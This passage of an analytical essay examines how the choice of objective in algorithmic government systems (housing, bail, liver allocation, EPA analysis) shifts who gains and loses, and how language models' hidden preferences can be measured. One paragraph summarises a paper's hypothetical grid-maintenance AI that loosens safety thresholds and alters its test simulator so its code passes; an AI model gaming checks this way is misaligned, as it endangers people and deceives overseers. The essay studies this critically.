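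The theorem is in some respects too pessimistic about government. A system that ranks families for housing has no power to sell the city's parks, so it cannot indefinitely worsen every aim left out of its objective. Laws and courts set minimum standards for some of those aims. Other aims improve along with the proxy, as when faster ambulances also increase public trust. Voters and auditors can also force a change of objective, although this protects people less if officials follow the system's output by default.

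In other respects the theorem makes the problem look easier than it is. It assumes one person with one utility function, which a divided council with incommensurable aims doesn't have. Its members may all reject a budget that leaves nothing for connection, but they will find it harder to agree on which aim is most pressing when they have to update the objective.

Updating also works only if people notice the damage in time. Journey times change within weeks of a new road opening, while a neighbourhood that the road cuts in half may decline over ten years. An annual review would show the shorter journeys but little of the decline, and by the time the decline was obvious, the road would be hard to remove. The careers of the officials in charge of the review may also depend on journey times.

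### How much optimisation can a proxy bear?

The transport table suggests that optimising an incomplete objective can help up to a point. A city that starts with one unit on journeys gains from each extra unit up to five, and at nine it is still no worse off than when it started. A city that starts with an even split loses from the first extra unit. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 examines more generally when optimising a proxy stops helping.

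Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a proxy as the goal plus an error:

proxy = goal + error

The paper then examines how the goal changes as a system selects options with higher and higher proxy scores. If both goal and error follow a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare, and the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does. With a variance of four for the goal and one for an unrelated error, each extra point on the proxy eventually adds about 0.8 of a point to the goal. Selecting high scores therefore still improves the goal, even though the proxy is almost no help in choosing between the very highest-scoring options.

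If the error is occasionally enormous, however, the highest scores come mostly from error. In one of the paper's examples, large errors also tend to occur where the goal's value is low, so pushing the proxy up drives the goal towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which optimisation is first useful, then useless, then harmful.

In the housing example, a few large errors can do much more harm at the top of the list than small errors spread evenly across the files. Suppose five of the 1,000 files contain a mistake that gives a family an absurdly high risk score. Those five families go to the top. If the city has 100 flats, it misallocates at most five of them, but if it has only five, it may misallocate them all. Majka and El-Mhamdi do not consider errors that people create deliberately, and they call for empirical work on how common extreme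 errors are in practice.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a much more capable system that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They imagine software that maintains the code for a power grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The danger comes from the software's competence, since an incompetent program making random changes could hardly get its code accepted and would probably do little harm.

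Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but they could not list every trick in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × K

K grows with the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible, and p is the highest chance that any single outcome has of being achievable by a capable system. If p is one in a million, the designer needs about a million acceptable alternatives, and K has to be multiplied accordingly.

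They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy to a moderate degree will improve on the starting point, as long as the default policies are not all equally good. In their model, the system maximises the proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from a default policy. A small weight on the proxy does restrain this system, because the penalty competes with the proxy.

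The law establishes that a safe degree of optimisation exists, but doesn't show how to find it. The pessimistic bound also depends on a strong assumption, that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. In a second version, Marklund and colleagues allow outcomes to fall into groups of equal value, but learning the value of one group still reveals nothing about the others. Real outcomes resemble each other in many more ways. For example, a council that regrets building one road through a neighbourhood has learned something about building the next. The proof therefore supports caution about very capable systems with wide powers, but is less relevant to a tool that ranks a waiting list.

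### The case against deciding by individual prediction

Most systems that governments use today have a narrower objective, to predict something about a person as accurately as possible. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call it "predictive optimization" when machine learning is used to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They examined eight such tools, including ones for bail, child welfare, hiring and credit.

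Their most important objection is that the target, the variable a model predicts, differs from the policy goal. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. Nobody can observe all crimes, so developers train the model to predict arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. A model that predicts arrests more accurately may be no better at predicting crime. Some goals also have too many parts for a single target to capture. An employer can correctly predict a salesperson's future sales and still hire someone who is rude to customers and colleagues.

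Even a perfect prediction would leave a second gap, because it wouldn't show whether help would change the outcome. Suppose family C has a 60 per cent risk of homelessness without a flat and 50 per cent with one, perhaps because debt is the main problem. Family D's risk is 30 per cent without a flat and 5 per cent with one. A model that ranks families by their risk without a flat would put C first, but a flat would reduce D's risk by 25 percentage points and C's by only 10. The city may still have good reasons, other than the predicted risk, to help C first.

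Policy decisions usually change the outcome being predicted, and officials have to know the size of that effect to choose well. For example, a high bail demand can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Supporters of prediction have compared some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have found no policy problem like this.

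They also object that training data rarely match the place where an agency uses the tool, social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups, a proper appeals process uses up much of the promised savings, and people game the scores. They found evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases, although for several tools the evidence was mostly partial or circumstantial, which they blame partly on secretive developers.

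In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before use. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they claim that the systems fail on their own terms. The demand for justification seems right for decisions that can deprive people of their liberty or their children. But the eight cases were chosen partly for their severe consequences, so they are a weaker basis for a presumption against every use of prediction.

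### What prediction does better than the alternatives

The best defence of these systems is that the alternatives also rely on proxies, often worse ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studied tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, where the existing process helps people who apply for rental assistance. In each group it followed, about 75 people became homeless within a year of the eviction filing, and about 50 of them had never applied. The county was in effect using applications as its proxy for need, so it missed most of the people it wanted to reach. A model can search the records for these people so that someone can contact them.

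Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, compared the public benefits of algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education with their net cost to the government. They found that each algorithm produced large benefits and paid for itself. They nevertheless recommend more development and careful evaluation before deciding whether to expand these programmes. Their figures cover only benefits that someone has managed to value, so they do not measure what happened to other aims.

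Individual predictions are worth making in some programmes but not in others. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that eviction outreach does much better when it targets individuals rather than neighbourhoods, whereas early warning systems in Wisconsin schools can deliver much of their value without individual predictions. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), one theoretical model favours individual targeting only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is large, because an agency can find most of the need by choosing the right areas if need is heavily concentrated. That model leaves out the cost of visits, which depends on how close together the people at risk live, and *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to this omission.

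An agency may also do better to spend money on screening more people than on improving its predictions. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two using records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. For models of the usual quality, which explain about a fifth of the variation in outcomes, a small increase in screening capacity generally found more of the worst-off than an equal-sized improvement in accuracy. An agency would still have to compare the costs of each.

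Prediction suits eviction outreach because the predicted outcome, homelessness, is close to what the programme aims to prevent, and an unnecessary visit does little harm. Bail decisions have neither advantage. For scarce benefits between these two cases, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. The city could draw lots among all families with a shelter risk above 20 per cent, instead of treating a family at 31 per cent as needier than one at 30. This limits how hard the city optimises an unreliable score, but a family at 21 per cent would sometimes be chosen over one at 60.

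## How does the choice of objective change who gains and who loses?

Most public decisions help some people more than others, so an objective function also determines how a system divides benefits between groups. Suppose a city can choose among three policies that affect two groups of equal size, and it knows exactly how much each group would benefit.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
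| First group's benefit | 90 | 50 | 41 |
| Second group's benefit | 10 | 40 | 41 |
| Sum | **100** | 90 | 82 |
| Product | 900 | **2,000** | 1,681 |
| Benefit to the worst-off group | 10 | 40 | **41** |

A system that maximises the sum will choose policy A. One that maximises the product will choose B, because a product falls sharply when either number is small. One that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group will choose C. Compared with A, policy C gives the first group 49 points less and the second group 31 points more.

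Data cannot show which of these rules is right, because applying them to the same facts can lead to different choices. Better data might show that the second group would get 15 points from policy A instead of 10, but not whether a gain of 31 points for one group is worth a loss of 49 for the other. A survey wouldn't settle it either, since the city would split evenly between A and C if everyone backed the policy that was best for their own group.

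Weights have a similar effect. If the city counts each point for the second group twice, the sums become 110, 130 and 123, and the system that chose A will choose B.

### When a system designs the policy itself

A system can also search for a new policy instead of choosing from a short list. Suppose it has to set a flat income tax and share the revenue equally among everyone. Without a tax, half the population earns 100 each and the other half earns 20. People earn less as the tax rises, and a tax rate of t cuts their earnings by t/2, so a 20 per cent tax cuts earnings by 10 per cent. After tax and the shared payment, each person has

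high earner's income = (1 − t/2) × (100 − 40t)

low earner's income = (1 − t/2) × (20 + 40t)

The best tax rate depends on what the system maximises:

| Objective | Tax rate | High earner | Low earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 0% | 100 | 20 |
| Product of the two incomes | 16% | 86 | 24 |
| Low earner's income | 75% | 44 | 31 |

The results depend heavily on how strongly people respond to tax, which has to be estimated from data. If people responded twice as strongly, the best rate for the low earner would fall from 75 to 25 per cent, and the system that maximises the product would set no tax. Even with a perfect estimate, the government would still have to choose among the three objectives.

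All three objectives also count only income, so they leave out the free time people gain when they work less because of the tax. A government that valued free time would choose yet another rate.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Developers can unintentionally shift benefits between groups by choosing a convenient proxy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health*, studied commercial software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. The software predicted each patient's future care costs, and the patients with the highest predicted costs got priority for help. According to slides on the study from SCAN Health Plan, an insurer, the software reached 70 million patients a year.

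Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The score predicted cost rather than need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them, and a very sick Black patient could have the same predicted cost as a healthier White patient. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. With a fixed number of places, about 29 in every 100 would have gone to different people.

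The software worked badly for a health system that wanted to help its sickest patients. But it predicted costs accurately, so a hospital that checked its predictions against later bills would have found nothing wrong. An insurer that wanted to control spending might have chosen cost as the target on purpose.

Developers could instead train such software to predict illness, for example the number of active chronic conditions each patient has. This would remove the link to past spending, but it would also be a choice, because a count treats a mild condition the same as a severe one.

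### Weighing one kind of mistake against another

Even when everyone agrees on what to predict, a government has to decide which mistakes are worse. A court that decides on bail can release someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, or detain someone who would have done no harm. Suppose the wrongful detention counts as one unit of harm and the violent crime as c units. If p is the chance that a defendant will commit such a crime, the expected harm from release is p × c and the expected harm from detention is 1 − p. The court should therefore release the defendant if

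p < 1 / (1 + c)

If a violent crime and a wrongful detention count equally, c is 1 and the court releases everyone whose risk is below 50 per cent. If the crime counts four times as much, the limit falls to 20 per cent, although the prediction for each defendant stays the same. Defendants with risks between 20 and 50 per cent then lose their freedom, while the people they might have attacked are safer.

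Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, describes a tool from the University of Cambridge and the police in Durham, England, that gives more weight to "dangerous errors" than to "cautious errors". As a result, it makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Manley points out that developers often give all errors the same weight without discussing the choice. She recommends stating and justifying the weights even when they are equal, because equal weights are also a policy.

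More accurate predictions create another choice, about who should benefit from them. In her essay for Brookings, Coyle cites a model in which algorithmic bail decisions would cut the US prison population by 40 per cent without raising reoffending. All of that benefit would go to defendants. A court could instead use the better predictions to prevent more crime while detaining as many people as before, in which case the benefit would go to potential victims.

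The 40 per cent reduction could also be uneven across groups. Coyle notes that the algorithm might deny bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups, partly because past arrests affect its predictions. Some scholars suggest requiring the algorithm to grant bail to the same proportion of each group, and expect it could still do better than human judges. But if the groups differ in predicted risk, this requires a different risk limit for each group, so a defendant with a 30 per cent risk might be released if he belonged to one group and jailed if he belonged to another. People who think the predictions are sound will see this as unfair, while those who think they reflect biased policing will see it as a correction.

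### Controlling grade inflation at some pupils' expense

The algorithm that replaced school exams in 2020 tied grades mostly to each school's past results. Suppose two schools each have 20 pupils taking mathematics, and in a normal year the first school gets eight A grades and the second gets none. A strict version of the rule would give each school the same grades again. If the second school had two exceptional mathematicians that year, neither could get an A, while the eighth-best pupil at the first school would get one even if she was weaker than both.

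If the objective is to prevent grade inflation at each school, this outcome fully meets it, because the number of A grades at each school has not changed. Universities and earlier graduates benefit because an A keeps its value, but strong pupils at schools with weak records lose out. Coyle writes that in the real case the algorithm lowered many thousands of grades, particularly at state schools in low-income areas, and that some of the best pupils missed the grades they needed for their university places.

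When the government switched to teachers' grades, it gave up controlling grade inflation. Pupils no longer suffered for their school's history, but those with generous teachers gained an unfair advantage over those with strict ones. Holding only the national distribution of grades steady would have left room for the two mathematicians to get their A grades. But someone would then have had to compare them with pupils at other schools, and the pandemic had removed the exams that normally make this possible.

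### How many years of life should a liver score count?

The way the United Kingdom allocates donor livers shows how the choice of objective can change who receives a life-saving treatment. Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre gave priority to the patients who needed one most urgently. The country then introduced a national scheme that offers most livers according to a transplant benefit score, which estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, expects it to produce more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

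Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain how the score's designers compared possible objectives. The designers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated who would receive livers using either model alone or a score that combined them. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, allocation by benefit reduced waiting-list deaths in simulation and produced the most years of life overall.

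"Benefit" still leaves open how far ahead to look. Consider two invented patients, and suppose for simplicity that doctors know how long each would live:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 12 |
| Gain over a lifetime | **37** | 11 |
| Gain within the next five years | 2 | **4** |

The younger patient gains far more over a lifetime. But a score that covers only five years counts at most five years of life for either patient, and the younger patient would have lived three of those anyway. The older patient ranks first unless the score covers more than 14 years.

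One reason to use a short horizon is that the older patient will die within a year without this liver, while the younger one has three years in which another might become available. Another is that doctors can predict the next few years better than the next few decades. But a short horizon leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain.

Published estimates of transplant benefit have this limitation too. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* uses restricted mean survival time, an average that ignores any years after a cut-off. It puts survival after a transplant at only 12.6 years for patients aged 18 to 29, many of whom could live for decades. On this measure, older patients seem to benefit more, with a transplant adding 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69 and 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29.

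After the UK scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients. Death rates evened out across age groups, and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting. Younger patients now wait on average 156 days longer than those over 60, according to agediscrimination.info. A longer wait is weak evidence of unfairness by itself, because less urgent cases can safely wait longer. Patient groups raised a more serious concern in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). They quoted a finding that the score predicts more benefit for some older patients who are too well to meet the usual listing criteria than for many younger patients with severe disease.

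NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the scheme several times. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and it adjusted the algorithm because of an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. It also created a separate priority group for patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure, in which someone with existing liver disease suddenly becomes critically ill. According to King's College Hospital, doctors listed 52 such patients, aged 39 to 52, during the pilot. Of these, 42 received transplants, and 77 per cent of the recipients were alive a year later. The ten who did not receive transplants died within 13 days.

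The priority group works like the floor in the transport budget. It protects patients whom the score served badly without requiring agreement on a new formula. More fundamental changes may follow. In March 2025, British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to a review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. By late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant was supporting work on any changes the review required.

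### Leaving health out of the total

An objective can also favour one group by omitting harm to another. The EPA's analysis of the turbine rule had this effect because the agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. EPA (2026) estimates that turbine operators will spend $19.4 million to meet tighter limits in some categories, but save between $53 million and $106 million because the rule loosens the limit for certain large, efficient turbines. Their estimated net gain is therefore between $34 million and $87 million. The analysis describes the harm from air pollution in words and estimates emissions in tons, but its dollar total excludes health effects.

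The emissions figures are much less favourable than the total. The efficient turbines burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles. The agency's yearly estimates for 2027 to 2032 show that the rule could reduce these emissions by a total of 765 tons or increase them by 220 tons, depending on how many efficient turbines companies build. The analysis also counts fuel savings over each turbine's 30-year life, but emissions only through 2032.

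On the lower estimate of construction, the efficient turbines built each year would save their operators about $10.4 million over 30 years and emit an extra 47 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. With future savings and harm both discounted at 3 per cent a year, the savings outweigh the harm only if each ton does less than about $11,000 of damage. The EPA's total doesn't include a price for this damage, so it would be the same whether a ton did $100 of damage or $100,000.

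The omission also makes it harder to compare the rule with its alternatives. Utility Dive reported that the agency had expected its 2024 proposal to cost $166 million but bring net benefits of up to $340 million, partly through better health. That proposal would have relied much more widely on equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*. The final rule is clearly better if only industry's costs count, but when health is included, the proposal has a large estimated net benefit and the final rule has no comparable figure.

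The EPA says it still recognises the "clear and well-documented benefits" of reducing both pollutants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026). It objects to how those benefits have been estimated. Earlier analyses often assigned each ton of pollution a national average benefit, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby. The EPA is also less confident about benefits where the air already meets national standards, and it may treat those separately. It plans to have outside experts review any new methods.

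Resources for the Future replies that the national standard is a policy decision, and that the EPA's 2024 review found evidence that fine particles cause deaths and have no safe threshold. It adds that the agency's software has long produced ranges as well as single estimates. Richard Revesz, a law professor quoted by public radio station KIOS, warns that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure.

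The agency's position is hardest to defend on costs. In the turbine analysis, the agency acknowledges that its cost estimates are uncertain, that its sample of turbines may be unrepresentative and that future demand is hard to predict, yet it still publishes dollar figures for costs. If it applied the same standard to costs and benefits, it would publish ranges for both or omit both.

The omission has less legal effect than some of the criticism suggests. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health. Presidents introduced the cost-benefit requirement through executive orders. Officials can therefore still protect health when the total leaves it out, and opponents can challenge them if they don't. The Environmental Defense Fund and three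 other groups have petitioned the agency to reconsider the rule. A system that only maximised the total would need an explicit limit to provide the protection the law provides now.

### Who makes these choices in practice?

Governments often leave these choices to the companies that sell them software. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) discuss Eric Loomis, who challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the court had used a commercial tool called COMPAS to assess his risk of reoffending. One issue was whether the tool took account of his sex. The federal government's lawyers conceded that this raised a serious constitutional question but advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case because it was unclear how COMPAS used that information. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever discussed the matter, and they conclude that the state left it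 to the vendor.

They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County provided its algorithm, including the weight of each factor, and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how to measure its success, so they could not have said whether it was maximising a sum, protecting the worst-off or doing something else.

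Mulligan and Bamberger's explanation is that agencies buy software under rules written for ordinary purchases. Those rules promote low prices, fair bidding and competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. When an agency makes policy openly, it usually has to give reasons, consider evidence and let the public comment. An agency would have to defend a written rule that gave priority to the patients who will cost the most, but if it buys software that does the same thing, it may have to defend only the price.

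Mulligan and Bamberger argue that a vendor can make policy when it decides what the system optimises, which variable it predicts, which data it learns from, what kind of model it uses and how staff interact with the results. They say agencies should treat these choices as policy decisions, with expert advice and public scrutiny, and buy systems whose design makes the built-in values visible. Their evidence is from 2019 and their legal argument is specific to the United States, but the incentive they describe is more general. A vendor saves money by selling the same objective to every customer, even if their priorities differ.

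Governments that control their own systems can also lose sight of the original choice of objective. Peru uses a household targeting system, SISFOH, to assess poverty and decide who is eligible for support. In a study discussed in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi argue that such systems can change how governments define social problems and whom they consider deserving. If a poor family falls outside the system's definition, it loses its benefits and is no longer officially counted as poor. Officials who later use that count to check the programme's coverage will wrongly conclude that it reaches everyone.

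## Do language models remove the need to state an objective?

A language model can choose between options even if nobody has written an objective function. A city council could give it the housing statute, the council's policy in plain words and two families' files, then ask which family should get the flat. The model would choose one and give reasons, and the council would never have to decide how many points a year of waiting is worth.

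This approach is most attractive where formulas do worst. A language model can take account of family ties that the housing formula left out, for example by reading a letter saying that a grandmother collects the children from school. Where politicians left an aim vague, as in Coyle's example of emergency loans, they can give the model the text of their compromise unchanged. The proof that no formula can match the councillors' view of the clinic and the burial ground is also less of an obstacle, because a language model doesn't have to give every option a number.

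Judges already make decisions without a formula. A statute on where a child should live after a divorce may list the child's wishes, schooling and safety without setting how much each counts. The judge hears both parents, weighs these factors and explains the decision. If society accepts this from a judge, it is fair to ask why it should demand a formula from software.

Choosing between two families still means trading one aim against another. Suppose family A has a 30 per cent risk of entering a shelter and has waited two years, while family B has a 20 per cent risk. The city repeatedly asks a model to choose between them, with a longer wait for B each time. If the model switches to B once B has waited more than six years, it treats four extra years of waiting as equal to ten percentage points of risk. Each year then has a weight of 2.5 points, which nobody chose or wrote down.

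### Where the weights come from

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. The model's answers therefore depend partly on what people have written, including text planted by interested parties, and on which problems people write about most. The developer then usually asks people to compare the model's answers, and trains it to give more of the kind they rate highly. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites work by Rozado, who gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational systems. The systems' answers leaned left after this later stage of training, while models that had not gone through it gave no consistent answers.

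Some developers also write down principles for their models. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to criticise and revise their own answers according to a list of principles. If the developer publishes such a list, anyone can read and debate it, but a principle of treating people fairly doesn't determine how much risk a year of waiting should offset.

The last source of weights is the request itself. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), a study of how models choose local projects within a budget, tells the model to maximise overall social welfare. This states an objective in words, but the model's training determines what "social welfare" includes and how much each part counts.

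### Recovering the weights from choices

Researchers can estimate these hidden weights by making a model choose many times. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question several times in both orders, then fitted this formula to the answers:

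chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value an outcome seems to have for the model, and σ² measures how much the value varies around that average. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the gap in value between two outcomes into a probability. If x and y have the same average value, the model should choose each half the time. If x is one unit higher and each variance is 0.5, it should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked whether the fitted values predicted choices they had held back. If those predictions are accurate, the model is choosing roughly as if it had a single objective function.

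The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models showed circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1 per cent of the cases sampled. Larger models also had more similar values, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because their training texts overlap.

They then tested models on 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had a language model answer in the role of various politicians. The models they tested clustered closely together on the left. The comparison with politicians is less reliable than the clustering, because no politician answered the questions.

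To find out how a model trades one good against another, Mazeika and colleagues described the value of N units of each good as

value = a × ln(N) + b

and estimated a and b from the choices. Suppose a is 1 for lives in both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same value as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. This is roughly the rate they reported for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

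Developers can change these values on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. However, another language model played the citizens, answering from six census profiles for each question. A real assembly would have to debate a great many pairs of outcomes to provide enough examples.

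### When the answer depends on the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives but let GPT-4o say that it had no preference. GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair among the 11 countries. Without the neutral option, some countries again ranked above others. The study averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so it did not exactly repeat the earlier experiment, but its result makes the claim that GPT-4o values an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one much less convincing.

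Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions and changed only the format, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In another test, where the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking for reasons before the rating changed some ratings considerably. This is a problem for the comparison with judges, because the city would want the model to explain its decisions, and asking for an explanation could change them.

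Mazeika and colleagues had already tried translating their questions, rewording them and adding typos, and found that the rankings from two models stayed very similar. They also noticed that models sometimes choose "A" whichever option it stands for. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because counting such answers as ties made their predictions more accurate.

Both sets of findings can be true, since a ranking of hundreds of outcomes can be stable overall even if many close choices flip. But close choices matter a great deal to a city with 100 flats. Suppose that putting family B's file first makes the model switch to B after seven years instead of six. The implied weight falls from 2.5 points a year to 2, and some families near 100th place gain or lose a home because of the order of the files.

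If a city knew that a model's answers favoured neither of two families, it could draw lots for a flat. But a ranked list doesn't show which places reflect a judgement and which are arbitrary.

Preferences found in this way may also have little effect outside such choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition. The sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better text 77 per cent of the time.

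This is some reassurance to anyone who fears that a model will quietly do better work for the policies it favours. It is less relevant to a city that asks a model to choose between families, because there the model is making the decision itself.

### Are newer models more consistent?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test on newer models. They prepared seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had the models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. Improving a statement should never make a model choose it less often, so a series of seven versions failed if the model chose any version less often than a worse one.

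The table shows the percentage of series that passed, with each model answering directly or working through the problem first, which developers call reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 80 |
| GLM-4.5 | 80 | 71 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25 | 58 |

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Size did not reliably predict performance, since Mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning. When the models compared two versions directly, they identified the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which version was better.

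The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole series, and most series did rise overall. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the versions, which may have raised its own score. The differences between subjects are harder to dismiss. Among models using reasoning, 89 per cent of series about saving lives and species passed, compared with 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. The models were therefore least consistent on subjects where people disagree about values, which are also where a government would find it hardest to write a formula.

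If two options are incommensurable, choosing either may be reasonable, so some of these reversals need not be mistakes. But a family that loses its place on the list after its need increases has a legitimate complaint whichever theory of value is correct.

Other evidence on newer models is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman found that a single ranking predicted 92 per cent of their seven models' held-back choices between policies. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes research in which smaller and older models made less consistent choices in market-like settings. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on trade-offs specific to AI and found that raising the stakes had a statistically significant effect on choices in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. Newer models can produce an orderly ranking, but a city can't assume that the newest or largest model will apply the same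 weights when the details of a case change.

Better measurement may help. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines choices from different kinds of tests, because no single test reveals all of a model's weights. It also allows for random lapses, so an occasional odd answer doesn't count as a preference.

A city might instead describe its aims in words and have a language model turn them into numbers for an ordinary formula. The council could at least read those numbers. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the numerical judgements models make from such descriptions did not fit one stable set of dollar values. The council would therefore have to check the numbers rather than assume they match its stated aims.

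### Four models divide a national budget

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán gave four models the same task, to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. They described each country's main problems and ran every combination of model and country six times. The models disagreed by enormous amounts on pensions and care for older people:

| Model | Share for Spain | Amount for Spain | Share for Germany |
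|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | $31 billion | 8% |
| Grok-4 | 11% | $44 billion | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | $64 billion | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | $100 billion | 20% |

In this exercise, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 would have given older people in Spain about $69 billion more a year, without any change in the law or the instructions. Proposals from the same model could also vary between runs. DeepSeek-V3 gave health 7 per cent of Spain's budget in one run and 24 per cent in another. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each proposed almost the same division for both countries, although the instructions described very different problems.

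All four models allocated far less to pensions than European governments do, and about four times as much to housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which the housing crisis gets more attention than routine pension payments. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the training text.

Their comparison with actual spending also exaggerates the gap. According to their benchmark, governments spend 40 to 45 per cent of social budgets on pensions, but its shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing already add up to more than 90 per cent. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, among other things, which left less for pensions. This doesn't affect the differences between the models, because all four had the same list of spending areas.

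Actual spending also differs from what the public wants, since much of it follows from promises that governments made decades ago. Khan and colleagues compared models with public opinion more directly. They told models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would, and measured the distance between the models' answers and those of real people. This distance was about six times the average distance between people in different countries when the instruction was simple, and still almost twice that average when it was carefully optimised. By this measure, a government would learn more about its citizens' views by surveying people in another country than by asking one of these models.

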